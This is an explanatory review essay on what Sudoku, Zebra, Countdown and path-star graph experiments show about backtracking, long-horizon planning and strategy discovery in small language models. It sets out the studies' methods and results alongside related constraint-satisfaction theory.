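# What Puzzle Experiments Can and Cannot Show About Reasoning in Language Models: Backtracking, Long-Horizon Planning and New Strategies

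## A Sudoku study and the limits its authors stated

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Its basic training, known as next-token prediction or causal language modelling, runs long sequences through the network and adjusts its parameters to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Although this procedure does not explicitly target reasoning, large models trained this way solve mathematics problems and write working programs. Researchers have argued for years about whether these models have a general ability to reason or skilfully recombine solutions from their training data.

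Ordinary text is poorly suited to settling the argument about reasoning in language models, because nobody can list everything a large model has read. Many researchers therefore study models under controlled conditions using toy tasks, which are small artificial problems with known rules and checkable answers. Constraint puzzles such as Sudoku, in which the solver must find values that satisfy a fixed set of rules, are a popular choice. An experimenter can generate hundreds of thousands of them, grade their difficulty and keep the test puzzles out of the training set. It is much less clear what a good score implies about planning in messier settings.

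Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) raised that doubt about their own results in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*. They trained a network that solved 94% of its test Sudokus, and they ended the paper by listing things their puzzles did not require. The network had 42 million parameters, tiny even by the commercial standards of the time. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four worked examples with each new Sudoku. The models completed none of 3,000 puzzles and got about one cell in ten right. None of these scores is a guide to what current models can do, but the study remains useful because readers can see exactly what went into the training data, and so what the network's success consisted of.

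### Seven strategies and a filter

A Sudoku is a partly filled 9×9 grid in which every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution. People and programs solve it by keeping a candidate set for each empty cell, the digits that could still go there, and shrinking these sets. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, print a board whose centre cell shares a row with 2, 7 and 9, a column with 1, 4, 5 and 8, and a box with 2, 3 and 5, so it must be 6. Ruling out values by deduction alone is called constraint propagation. Every step is certain, so the solver never has to undo one.

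A strategy here is a reusable procedure that solves a class of problems or makes progress toward solving them. Shah and colleagues used a Sudoku-solving program with seven strategies, all common among human players.

| Strategy | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lone single | A cell has one candidate left | Fills the cell |
| Hidden single | A digit fits in only one cell of a row, column or box | Fills the cell |
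| Naked pair | Two cells of a row, column or box have the same two candidates and no others | Removes both digits from the other cells of that row, column or box |
| Naked triplet | Three cells have the same three candidates and no others | Removes those three digits in the same way |
| Locked candidate | All places for a digit within a box lie on one row or column | Removes the digit from the rest of that row or column |
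| XY-wing | A pivot cell has candidates X and Y; one cell in line with it has X and Z, another has Y and Z | Removes Z from every cell in line with both of the others |
| Unique rectangle | Three corners of a rectangle have the same two candidates, and the fourth has at least one of them | Removes both digits from the fourth corner |

Only the two singles put a digit on the board. The other five strategies narrow the candidate sets, and the program may need several of them in a row before it can fill one cell. Some take real thought, such as the XY-wing. Its pivot cell must be X or Y. If it is X, one of the other two cells must be Z, and if it is Y, the other must be Z. Either way, Z can be ruled out for any cell that shares a row, column or box with each of those two cells. This argument involves two cases but no tentative entries, and its conclusion is as certain as that of a lone single.

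The puzzles came from a public collection, whose size Qin and colleagues give as about 3 million. According to OpenML (2022), a repository that hosts a copy, the boards start with 19 to 31 digits filled in. Shah and colleagues ran their seven-strategy program on the collection and removed every puzzle it could not solve, which was more than a third of them. They used 1.8 million of the remaining 1.9 million or so for training and 100,000 for testing.

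The board with the 6 in the middle is the kind of puzzle such a filter catches. Qin and colleagues also solved it with a program that uses seven human strategies. After five certain entries, the program ran out of deductions and had to guess. It put a 1 where 1 or 6 could go, then a 3 where 3 or 9 could go, then a 6 where 6 or 8 could go. After more than thirty further entries, it reached a cell with no possible digit. It replaced the 6 with an 8, which also failed, so it went back one guess further and replaced the 3 with a 9. It could then fill in the rest of the board. This process is called backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state after a tentative choice has led to a dead end, and trying another choice. A search trace is a written record of the states such a search visited, including the dead ends. Qin and colleagues trained models on search traces, whereas the training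 data of Shah and colleagues contained none.

They used the filter to ensure that every remaining puzzle could be solved efficiently. Sudoku generalized to boards of any size is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the board. Each of the seven strategies, however, runs in polynomial time. Theorists have worked out formal conditions under which deduction alone is enough, but the filter didn't use them because it only checked whether the program finished each puzzle.

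### What the order of the cells did

The network used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with eight layers. Each cell was represented by three tokens, one each for its row, column and digit. A training sequence listed the given cells and then the solution cells, and the network was trained to predict only the solution cells. The format had no token for removing a digit, so every entry was final.

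The experimenters varied the order in which the solution listed its cells. The fixed order ran from top left to bottom right, the random order shuffled the cells, and the solver's order was the one in which the seven-strategy program filled them. That program always tried its easier strategies first, so it tended to fill easy cells early. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is correct.

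| Order during training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Solver's | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's, with beam search of width 3 | 96.07% | 91.36% |
| Solver's, with beam search of width 5 | 98.03% | 94.21% |

The difference makes sense because the top-left cell of a hard puzzle may be among the last that a person could fill, so a network that has to fill it first must solve most of the puzzle internally before writing anything. In the solver's order, the next digit can always be deduced from what is already on the board. The network then learns from the two position tokens where a deduction is available, and from the digit token what the deduction yields.

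To find out whether the remaining errors came from choosing cells or from filling in digits, Shah and colleagues let the solver pick each cell and asked the network only for the digit. The network trained on the solver's order then got 99.02% of cells right, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing a cell too early, while an easier one was still open. The network overlooked cells that were easy because of their box more often than those that were easy because of their row or column, perhaps because the input gives a cell's row and column but leaves its box implicit.

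One wrong digit also tends to cause more, since every later deduction relies on an incorrect board. At 94% accuracy per cell, the network would fully solve only about one in twenty puzzles with 50 empty cells if its errors were independent. It solved 87%, so its errors must be strongly clustered in the same puzzles.

Beam search reduces the effect of an early mistake. It keeps several partial solutions (five, at width 5) rather than committing to the most likely token at every step, drops the less probable ones as it goes, and outputs the most probable one at the end. Unlike backtracking, it cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped. The experimenters applied this procedure when generating solutions, and nothing in the training data corresponds to it. With beam search, the network solved 95.43% of 18,000 puzzles from an earlier study, close to the 96.6% solved by a recurrent network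 whose designers had built the structure of Sudoku into it.

The same hints did very little for the network that had trained on random orders: its cell accuracy rose by about three points, to 54.57%. Being told where to look is of no use to a network that has not learned what to do there. Work on masked diffusion models, which start from an all-blank answer and can fill its positions in any order, supports this reading and also corrects it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, imposed the human-style order of the 2024 study on a diffusion model with a billion parameters and got 76.6% of puzzles right, which was worse than the 82.0% from simply filling whichever cell the model was most confident about. After fine-tuning on the human-style order, accuracy jumped to 97.8%. An order that the researchers derived from the model's own probabilities reached 97.5% after the same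 treatment. (They used another puzzle collection, so none of these numbers compare directly with the 94.21%.)

The 2024 paper called training on the solver's steps necessary, which holds for the left-to-right networks it studied. In a follow-up that shares an author with that paper, *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model of only 6 million parameters on the same puzzles without teaching it an order for filling the cells. The model solved 6.88% of the puzzles when it filled cells at random and 89.49% when it always chose the cell with the widest gap between its two most probable digits, so its probabilities already contained information about which cells were easy.

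### Candidate sets in the output scores

A correct answer leaves open how the network got there. Shah and colleagues looked for the candidate sets that human players write in the corners of cells. They stopped solutions at various points, from 35 filled cells to 75, and for every empty cell they appended its row and column to the sequence, which forces the network to score all the digits for that cell whether or not it would have chosen it next. If the solver's candidate set $f^*$ for the cell had $k$ members, they took the network's $k$ highest-scoring digits as its own set $m$ and computed the overlap

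$$\frac{|f^* \cap m|}{|f^*|}.$$

The average was 93.19% with 35 cells filled and rose to 99.37% with 75. The training data contained no lists of candidates. The paper's abstract calls the method linear probing, which normally means training a small classifier on a network's internal activations. The researchers instead read the model's output scores directly, so no probe could have learned the answer by itself.

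The comparison supplies the size of the set, so three digits drawn at random from nine would match, on average, a third of a three-member set. The percentage also covers only puzzles that the network went on to solve. It averages over all empty cells, so it doesn't separate digits that the row, column or box rules out directly from digits that only an XY-wing would remove. The result is decent evidence that the network tracks which digits remain possible across the whole board, but weaker evidence that it uses the seven strategies to do so.

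### The same recipe on Zebra puzzles

A Zebra puzzle, also called an Einstein riddle, gives verbal clues about a row of people and asks who has which attributes. The paper's example has three people (Ali, Rose and Randy), three house colours and three drinks. Like the filtered Sudokus, it can be solved without guessing. The person with orange juice is immediately to the left of the one with coffee, and the beer drinker is somewhere to the left of the indigo house. Beer therefore can't be last, and because juice and coffee are adjacent, beer must be first, juice second and coffee third. Rose is first and Randy does not drink orange juice, so Randy is third and Ali is in the middle. Randy's house is gold, so Ali's is indigo and Rose's is silver.

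The researchers generated only puzzles that can be solved without backtracking. They wrote a solver that combines up to three clues at a time and never backtracks, added random clues to a puzzle until this solver could finish it, and then deleted the clues it had not used. With the solver's order, a network trained on about 300,000 such puzzles, with three to six people and as many attributes, solved 91.17%, or 92.04% with beam search of width 5. With random order, almost no puzzles were solved, as before. With fixed order, 79.36% were solved, far more than on Sudoku, which the researchers attributed to the many small puzzles in the set.

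So the pattern appeared in more than one game. But in both the Sudoku and Zebra experiments, a program that never guesses selected the puzzles given to the network, and this property matters most for the question of planning.

### Steps that always count as progress

Shah and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that Sudoku requires less long-term planning than some harder benchmarks, because "any cell we can make progress on is progress". In Countdown, a number game, not every legal move is progress. The player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. Qin and colleagues give an example with the target 16 and the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22.

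A player might start with 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 18, 11 and 22. Subtracting 11 from 22 looks reasonable, but it leaves 18 and 11, which can make 7 or 29 but not 16. The player has to go back to 18, 11 and 22 and try something else. Dividing 22 by 11 gives 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

Both 22 − 11 and 22 ÷ 11 are legal moves, and no rule marks either as better. Each uses up its two numbers, so a bad move removes numbers that a good one would have needed. By contrast, a correct Sudoku digit can only make the remaining cells easier to fill, and the deduction that produced it also proves that it belongs there.

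The planning horizon of a choice is the number of steps ahead one must evaluate before its value becomes clear. For a Sudoku deduction, it is effectively zero. In this Countdown problem it is one further operation, and the four numbers allow only 1,152 sequences of moves. The wrong 3 on the Sudoku board had a much longer horizon, with dozens of entries between the guess and the first contradiction. A decision about how to organize a year's work may have an even longer horizon, and no sign of failure as clear as an empty candidate set.

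The paper's title refers to search, and the networks did search in one sense. They scanned a board for a cell where they could already make a deduction, which was the hard part for them. Planning usually requires a different kind of search, which involves considering possible futures and abandoning some of them. The experiments did not measure that ability, and a network without it could have scored 100%.

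This limit comes from how the authors selected their puzzles, although they attributed it to Sudoku itself. The public collection they drew from also contains the board that needed three guesses. Kim and colleagues later tested models on the discarded puzzles, each of which needs backtracking, a strategy outside the seven, or both. Accuracy fell from 87.18% to 32.57% for the 42-million-parameter network trained on the solver's order, and from 89.49% to 49.88% for the small diffusion model. Kim and colleagues interpreted the smaller drop as a sign of robustness, and suggested that a diffusion model learns more about the puzzle because its training makes it fill in blanks in every possible arrangement.

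The 32.57% figure doesn't measure an ability to backtrack, because neither model could retract a digit. Where a puzzle came down to one choice between two digits, a random guess would have been right half the time. Other successes may reflect a deduction that the seven strategies omit, or look-ahead inside the network before it wrote the digit, and the total doesn't show how many came from each. The failures also have mixed causes. To isolate backtracking, an experiment would first have to divide the discarded puzzles into those that a further deductive strategy can solve and those that require a guess.

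### Strategies already implicit in the data

Another limit stated in the conclusion is that the network never had to invent a strategy to solve a test puzzle. The filter ensured this too, because the program with seven strategies could finish every training and test puzzle.

A new strategy is one that was neither in a model's training data nor supplied to it, so a strategy can be called new only relative to a particular model and dataset. This network started out untrained and saw only the training puzzles, which makes its dataset unusually easy to identify. Studies of larger systems generally compare a model with its base model, the version before the further training under study. That training is often reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own outputs, in these studies usually for a correct final answer. Because the base model has already been trained on an enormous amount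 of text, it is much harder to establish that a strategy was absent from its training data.

Even in the clean case, it is debatable whether the network discovered strategies. The training sequences contained cells and digits but did not explicitly represent strategies such as the naked pair or the XY-wing, so the network had to work out from their results whatever it does in place of the five eliminating strategies. But the program had applied those strategies to order the cells, so the training data reflected them throughout. Recovering a procedure from 1.8 million examples of its results is different from finding one that no example reflects. The test puzzles did not require the network to find a procedure of the second kind, so its accuracy is not evidence either way about whether it could.

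### A toy task, and a hope that the results generalize

The broadest limit the authors stated is that they studied a synthetic toy task, while real-world reasoning and planning can be much more abstract. A Sudoku board has a known set of possible moves, complete rules and a checkable answer. Someone who plans a product launch or a medical trial must first decide what the options are, usually lacks some of the relevant facts, and may never learn whether another plan would have done better. Puzzle accuracy measures only how well a model solves a problem that has already been fully defined. The authors also said they had not tried probabilistic puzzles or puzzles without explicit rules.

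In the same conclusion, Shah and colleagues also wrote that their tasks capture many types of constraint problem and that they believed the framework and results should generalize to other settings. This is compatible with the limits they stated if "other settings" means other problems that can be solved entirely through steps that are certain. The Zebra puzzles are an example and give the belief some support. The training recipe carried over from Sudoku, but the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle and did not test for transfer, meaning whether training on one kind of task changes performance on another.

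The belief is hard to extend to open-ended planning for a practical reason. The gain from 7.2% to 87.18% came from using a program that could already solve every puzzle and could therefore list the steps in a helpful order. For most plans that people care about, no such program exists, and if one did, there would be less need for the model. The diffusion results of Kim and colleagues reduce this difficulty somewhat, because their model found a workable order without a solver, but it still learned from finished solutions to puzzles that could be solved by deduction alone. Shah and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem when they named producing such step-by-step data efficiently as a challenge in building more general reasoning systems.

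## What theory says about search and planning

Shah and colleagues knew that their puzzles required no guessing because a program had solved each one without it. For some constraint problems, the structure of the rules alone is enough to prove that no guessing is needed.

### When a solver never has to turn back

A constraint problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. Its constraint graph has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a rule. *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (Freuder, 1982) relates the shape of this graph to how much deduction is enough to rule out every dead end before the search begins.

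Take three variables A, B and C, each with possible values 1 to 4, and the rules A < B and B < C, so that the graph is a chain. A solver who starts with A = 3 must choose B = 4 and then has no value left for C. To prevent this, the solver can first delete every value that has no partner in a neighbouring variable. A loses 4, B loses 1 and 4, and C loses 1. Because B is now 2 or 3, A also loses 3 and C loses 2. This leaves {1, 2} for A, {2, 3} for B and {3, 4} for C. A solver who now fills A, B and C in that order, obeying the rules at each step, always reaches a full solution.

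This kind of deletion establishes local consistency, in this case at level 2. A problem is k-consistent if, whenever the values chosen for any k − 1 variables obey the rules, any other variable can be given a value that also obeys them. It is strongly k-consistent if it is also j-consistent for every j smaller than k. The width of an order of the variables is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable shares a line with. The width of the graph is the smallest width of any order, which is 1 for the chain.

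Freuder's condition is that a solver who follows an order of width $w$ never has to backtrack if the problem is strongly $k$-consistent and

$$k > w.$$

This holds because, when the solver reaches a variable, at most $w$ earlier variables restrict it. Their values are already compatible, so consistency at level $w + 1$ ensures that some value fits them all. A graph without loops has width 1, so level 2 is always enough.

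A triangle needs more. Suppose three Sudoku cells in one row have the candidates {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Every candidate has a partner in each of the other cells, so deletion at level 2 removes nothing. But a solver who starts by putting 1 in the third cell leaves only 2 for both of the others. The triangle has width 2, so Freuder's condition calls for level 3. A solver working at that level notices that 1 in the third cell and 2 in the first leave nothing for the second, and can then delete the 1. The naked pair strategy reaches the same conclusion in one move. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A solver who fills the first two cells first never meets a dead end here, even without the deletion.)

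The condition has little practical use for a whole Sudoku. Each cell shares a rule with 20 others, and the last cell in any order comes after all 20 of them, so an empty grid has width 20 and would need strong 21-consistency. The digits given at the start make the graph sparser, but the computation needed to establish consistency rises steeply with its level. Running a solver, as Shah and colleagues did, is a more realistic test.

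*A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Bounded Search* (Freuder, 1985) bounds the search effort for problems where some backtracking remains. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the largest part of the graph that stays connected when any single variable is removed, rather than the size of the whole graph. For two triangles that share one corner, that size is three variables instead of five.

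### NP-completeness and the 9×9 board

The reference article *Constraint Satisfaction* notes that constraint problems are NP-hard in general, whereas algorithms for local consistency run in polynomial time. Shah and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that generalized Sudoku, which allows boards of any size, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and can translate every other problem with that property into a Sudoku in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time solution, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, any fixed list of polynomial-time strategies must fail on some boards.

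The same conclusion does not follow for 9×9 boards. There are finitely many of them, so one enormous table could in principle hold every puzzle with its solution, and ordinary backtracking programs solve them in a fraction of a second. Shah and colleagues inferred from NP-completeness that for some Sudoku puzzles no polynomial-time strategy is likely to make progress. This is reasonable for boards of growing size, but at a single fixed size every strategy that always finishes counts as polynomial-time. Whether someone can finish a particular 9×9 puzzle without guessing depends on the rules they are allowed to use.

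### A guess for one solver, a deduction for another

Suppose the row with the three cells above has two more empty cells, so that the candidates for its five empty cells are {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. A program that uses only the lone single and the hidden single is stuck in this row, because every empty cell has at least two candidates and every missing digit has at least two possible places. If the rest of the board offers no help, the program must guess. A program that also uses the naked pair can delete the 1 from the third cell and write a 3 there without guessing, so the same puzzle no longer requires backtracking.

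Another possible rule is to suppose that a cell contains a certain digit, follow the consequences, and delete the digit if they lead to a contradiction. The deletion is certain, so the rule counts as constraint propagation, but it takes the same work as making a guess and taking it back. Whether a puzzle needs backtracking therefore depends on the solver's rules, and a count of guesses measures how hard the puzzle is for that solver.

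The public collection that Shah and colleagues used rates each puzzle's difficulty by how much another program had to guess. (The paper describes the rating as the maximum depth of guessing in one place and as the average number of guesses in another.) The seven-strategy program solved every test puzzle without guessing, including some rated between 3 and 3.5. The trained network solved about half of the puzzles in that range and almost all of the lowest-rated ones. This drop in accuracy does not measure how well the network backtracks, because none of the puzzles required guessing under the seven strategies.

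### Three demands that "planning" can cover

When people call a task a test of planning, they may mean that it takes many steps, that it involves trying options that may fail, or that a bad choice causes trouble only later. Each of these can occur without the other two. Adding two 500-digit numbers by hand takes about 500 steps, but none of them requires a guess. Opening a door with one of three similar keys takes few steps. Any key may be the wrong one, but a wrong key fails immediately.

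An early choice can reduce later rewards even in a short task that never requires a second attempt. In a two-move game with known rules, a player first chooses whether to take £5 or pass. A player who passes then receives £100, while a player who takes the £5 receives nothing more. Neither choice leads to a dead end, and the player never has to try anything twice. But a player who compares only the immediate payoffs will wrongly take the £5.

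The filtered Sudokus required many steps, but they didn't require tentative choices or the late discovery of bad ones. The Countdown problem with the target 16 took only three operations, but it required tentative choices, and a bad one became apparent an operation later. The Sudoku on which Qin and colleagues' program had to guess combined all three demands, which can be far harder than meeting them separately. A solver that must make ten two-way guesses before any contradiction can appear may have to try 1,024 combinations, whereas it would have to undo at most ten guesses if each wrong one failed immediately.

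### The path-star graph

Shah and colleagues presented their work partly as a reply to a puzzle that seems much easier than Sudoku. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. It uses a graph in which several arms of equal length lead out from a centre. The network receives the graph's links in shuffled order, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out that arm, starting from the centre.

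*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three arms leading out from node 4: 4→5→10→6, 4→8→2→7 and 4→9→1→3. The network receives the arms only as nine separate links in shuffled order, and the goal is node 7. A solver starting at 4 can go to 5, 8 or 9, and discovers a wrong choice only at the end of the arm. Working back from the goal is easy, because 7 comes after 2, 2 after 8, and 8 after 4, which gives the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

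In next-token training, the network predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. To predict the 2, the network receives 4 and 8, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 8. It can predict the 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues.

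The shortcut works everywhere except at the 8, because three links start from the centre. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it no longer makes errors on the later nodes from which it could learn to trace the arm backwards. It can then learn this only from its errors on the 8, which is hard because several lookups must all be right before the prediction improves at all.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of network on 200,000 graphs of each size. The table gives the results for the largest network, a version of GPT-2 already trained on text. In reversed training, the network had to produce the same path from goal to centre. Teacherless training replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, so the network had to predict the whole arm from the graph alone.

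| Arms, and nodes per arm including the centre | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the network did no better than picking an arm at random. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on the graphs with 20 arms, which they struggled to learn at all. GPT-2 also stayed at chance when its only task was to predict the first node. The shortcut therefore does harm by using up the training signal from the rest of the path, because the signal that remains is too weak to learn from. Teacherless training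 was less dependable than it looks in the table. Of the two kinds of network that had not been trained on text beforehand, one solved only the smallest graph with this method and the other solved none.

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that no procedure added after training can repair the failure, but this seems too strong for their own puzzle. The networks could follow any arm correctly, so a simple program could start them on each arm in turn and stop when one reached the goal. The network would still not have learned to choose the right arm, because the program would do that for it.

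Frydenlund repeated the standard experiment with smaller networks and ten times as many training examples, and none of 11 training runs succeeded at any size from two to five arms. Frydenlund then kept the links of each arm together in order and put the centre and goal before the graph. With this layout, all 11 runs succeeded at every size, still with next-token training. When the links were shuffled again, every run failed. Frydenlund acknowledged that the easier layout reveals much of the structure the network was supposed to work out, but the result still shows that next-token training does not cause the failure by itself.

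Shah and colleagues replied that networks can learn complex reasoning tasks through next-token training without search traces. The two results are compatible, because both depended on the order of the answer. In the solver's order, each Sudoku digit follows from the board so far, just as each node of a reversed path follows from the one before. The fixed order resembles the forward path, since some cells come before the ones that determine them. The parallel isn't exact, because the network trained on the fixed order still got more than half of the individual cells right. Contradicting the path-star result would have required a network that learned to write digits whose justification appears only later in the answer, and the solver's order contains no such digits.

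They disagree about how far each result extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author has to plan a plot twist before writing the scenes that set it up. They had not tested this, and they listed very large models and ordinary text among the cases their experiments did not settle.

### The best next step can be the worst choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, made a more general argument about language model agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They described step-by-step reasoning as a policy that gives each available action $a$ in the current state $s$ a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$, such as its plausibility as a next step, and takes the action with the highest score:

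$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s,a).$$

Their proof uses an example much like the £5 game. Suppose the score ranks action a above action b. The proof constructs a world in which neither action gives an immediate reward, the only move after a also gives none, and the only move after b gives a reward of M. The greedy policy chooses a and gets 0, so it loses M, which can be arbitrarily large.

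Beam search has the same problem. If it keeps B partial solutions, it will drop b after the first step in a world where B + 1 worthless actions all score higher than b. A policy that simulates one further move before choosing adds up the rewards, finds M, and takes b.

One step is enough only because the payoff lies one step away. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues considered a policy that adds up the next $k$ payments, and constructed a world in which every reward arrives one payment later than that. If a task has $H$ steps and $R_{\max}$ is the largest single payment, the policy can fall short of the best result by at least

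$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, a policy based on the next four rewards can miss four full rewards.

The proof does not connect the local score with long-run results, although the greedy choice would be optimal if the score equaled the true long-run value of each action. The policy with lookahead can also use correct simulations and the actual rewards, which the greedy policy cannot, so the two differ in information as well as method. The argument also depends on what counts as reasoning, because a model that writes out the consequences of two options before choosing one is both reasoning step by step and looking ahead.

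In the experiments, language models answered questions by moving through a network of facts, one link at a time. The researchers made sure each question had a valid path. On one question set, accuracy averaged over four models and two agent designs was 59.8% with single-step choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with limited lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE, the researchers' own planner. FLARE simulates several possible futures, uses a language model to score them, and plans again after every move.

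Wang and colleagues also planted traps at the first step, which were actions that had a high local score but led to a poor outcome. Single-step choice selected a trap 55.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for lookahead and 17.8% for FLARE. When the researchers forced a correct first action, the methods performed about equally, which is good evidence that early choices mattered. Beam search complicates this explanation, because it selected a trap 71.9% of the time and still answered more questions correctly than single-step choice.

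These results support the claim that lookahead helped these agents on this kind of task. Results from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with text commands, fit less well with the stronger claim that better reasoning cannot replace an explicit planner. An agent that alternated written reasoning with actions succeeded 61.3% of the time, and 77.8% with FLARE added. A model trained with RL to think before acting, whose lookahead Wang and colleagues classed as partial, reached almost the same rate, 77.4%, without FLARE.

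### From worst cases to trained models

The proof about greedy choice shows that for any local score that prefers one action to another, following that score fails in at least one world. The agent's average performance depends on how often it encounters such worlds, which the proof does not estimate.

NP-completeness supports a similar prediction. When a network writes a fixed number of tokens per cell, its computation grows only polynomially with the size of the board. If P ≠ NP, the network must fail on some sufficiently large Sudokus, however it was trained. The theorem does not establish how large or how common those boards are, or predict accuracy on 9×9 puzzles.

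Results about learning also depend on assumptions about the learner. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that if a network must combine $l$ subroutines from a set $C$, and only the first token indicates whether the combination is right, the search takes time on the order of $|C|^l$. With ten candidate subroutines and four steps, there are 10,000 combinations. But a network biased towards using the same subroutine at every step would have only ten to try, and tracing an arm of a path-star graph backwards does repeat a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan listed this exception. The evidence that networks fail on path-star graphs comes from the experiments, not from the bound.

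A proof that a network could solve a task is an equally poor guide to whether training will teach the network to solve it. Frydenlund proved that the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, can in principle solve the path-star task, but the training runs with shuffled links failed.

Worst-case results are more useful for designing experiments. In the proof about limited lookahead, the policy fails because each reward arrives just after the last step it considers. An experimenter could delay the reward by more and more steps, keeping the rules and the total number of steps the same, to find the point at which a model's choices fall to chance. An average score cannot reveal that point when the puzzles differ in length, in the guesses they require and in how long a mistake takes to show.

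## Small models trained on puzzles that require backtracking

Shah and colleagues' training data contained no wrong entries, so their networks had no examples of undoing one. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) supplied such examples by training a language model on written records of a program's searches for solutions to Countdown problems, including the dead ends. Later studies kept this approach and examined whether the benefits of learning from dead ends outweigh the drawbacks.

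### Search traces against finished solutions

Qin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two kinds of data. Trace models learned from complete records of depth-first searches, which follow one line of choices until it succeeds or fails, then go back to the latest choice with an untried option. Solutions-only models learned from the same records with every dead end removed. The networks had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

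The Countdown program attempted 500,000 problems and solved 57% of them. To save time, it skipped branches where the sum of the remaining numbers was too far from the target, so it sometimes missed the solution. The solutions-only model trained on the 285,000 problems the program had solved. The Sudoku program solved about 98% of the boards in the public collection.

At test time, a trace model searched within one long output of up to 4,096 tokens. A solutions-only model can't take back a step, so the researchers had it write many independent answers, a method called parallel sampling, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. They tested both kinds of model on 200 new problems per game and compared them at equal amounts of computation. Computation grows faster than output length because the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones. By the paper's formula,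 the Countdown network uses about as much computation to write one 4,096-token trace as to write eleven 512-token answers, although the trace is only eight times as long as one answer.

At every budget, the solutions-only model did better on Countdown and the trace model did better on Sudoku. In both games, each doubling of the budget improved the solutions-only model by roughly the same amount, but improved the trace model less each time.

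Parallel sampling needs a way to recognize a correct answer, which is easy to provide for a puzzle. When Qin and colleagues took the most common Countdown answer instead of checking each one, accuracy fell to about the level of a single attempt. The result therefore applies to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

### Why the dead ends hurt on Countdown

Qin and colleagues attribute the trace model's poor result on Countdown to two causes. The first is that it imitated a program that searched poorly. The model tended to hit many dead ends on the same problems where the program had. It did not improve on Countdown as its size increased from 3 million to 144 million parameters, while the solutions-only model kept getting better. At 17 million parameters, the trace model was already close to the program's success rate, so it had little more to learn from imitation. Training on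 a mixture of 32 search methods raised both the success rate that imitation could reach and the model's accuracy, but the solutions-only model remained more accurate.

The other cause is verbosity. The traces spelled out every operation, even when only two numbers were left and the possible results were easy to work out. Qin and colleagues suspected that this kept the network from doing any of the work internally, so they trained another model on traces with one step left out. It solved 124 of the 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original trace model, and performed about as well as the solutions-only model. (The paper says that it solved everything the original had solved and more, but its own table shows that it missed 19 of those 102.)

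To explain why Sudoku gave the opposite result, the researchers proposed that backtracking helps when a search is deep. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. To test this, they made Countdown deeper by joining two problems, so that the first four numbers had to make the fifth and the remaining four had to make the target. Adding a fifth number to the original game would instead have raised the number of possible sequences from 1,152 to 46,080. The solutions-only model's lead shrank, and in some comparisons it reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The trace model's lead shrank for the larger network, but the result for the smaller network was unclear.

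These tests make depth a plausible part of the explanation. But with 200 problems, a score near 50% could be off by about seven points either way, so small gaps are weak evidence. The trace model also learned from a program that solved 98% of the Sudoku boards but only 57% of the Countdown problems. And many of the Sudokus probably needed no backtracking. Shah and colleagues' seven-strategy program solved nearly two thirds of the same collection without guessing. Qin and colleagues used a similar set of strategies, and their accuracy figures don't separate out the boards that required a guess.

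### Fewer mistakes than the program that supplied the data

The solutions-only model found Countdown answers with far fewer mistakes than the program whose solutions it had learned from. Qin and colleagues measured mistakes by counting dead ends before the right answer for the program and the trace model, and samples needed for the solutions-only model. The solutions-only model needed fewer than ten samples on most of the problems it solved. They also compared which problems each solver finished within a given number of mistakes, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of problems both solved by the number at least one solved. The problems solved by the trace model overlapped heavily with those solved by the program, while those solved by the solutions-only model overlapped much less.

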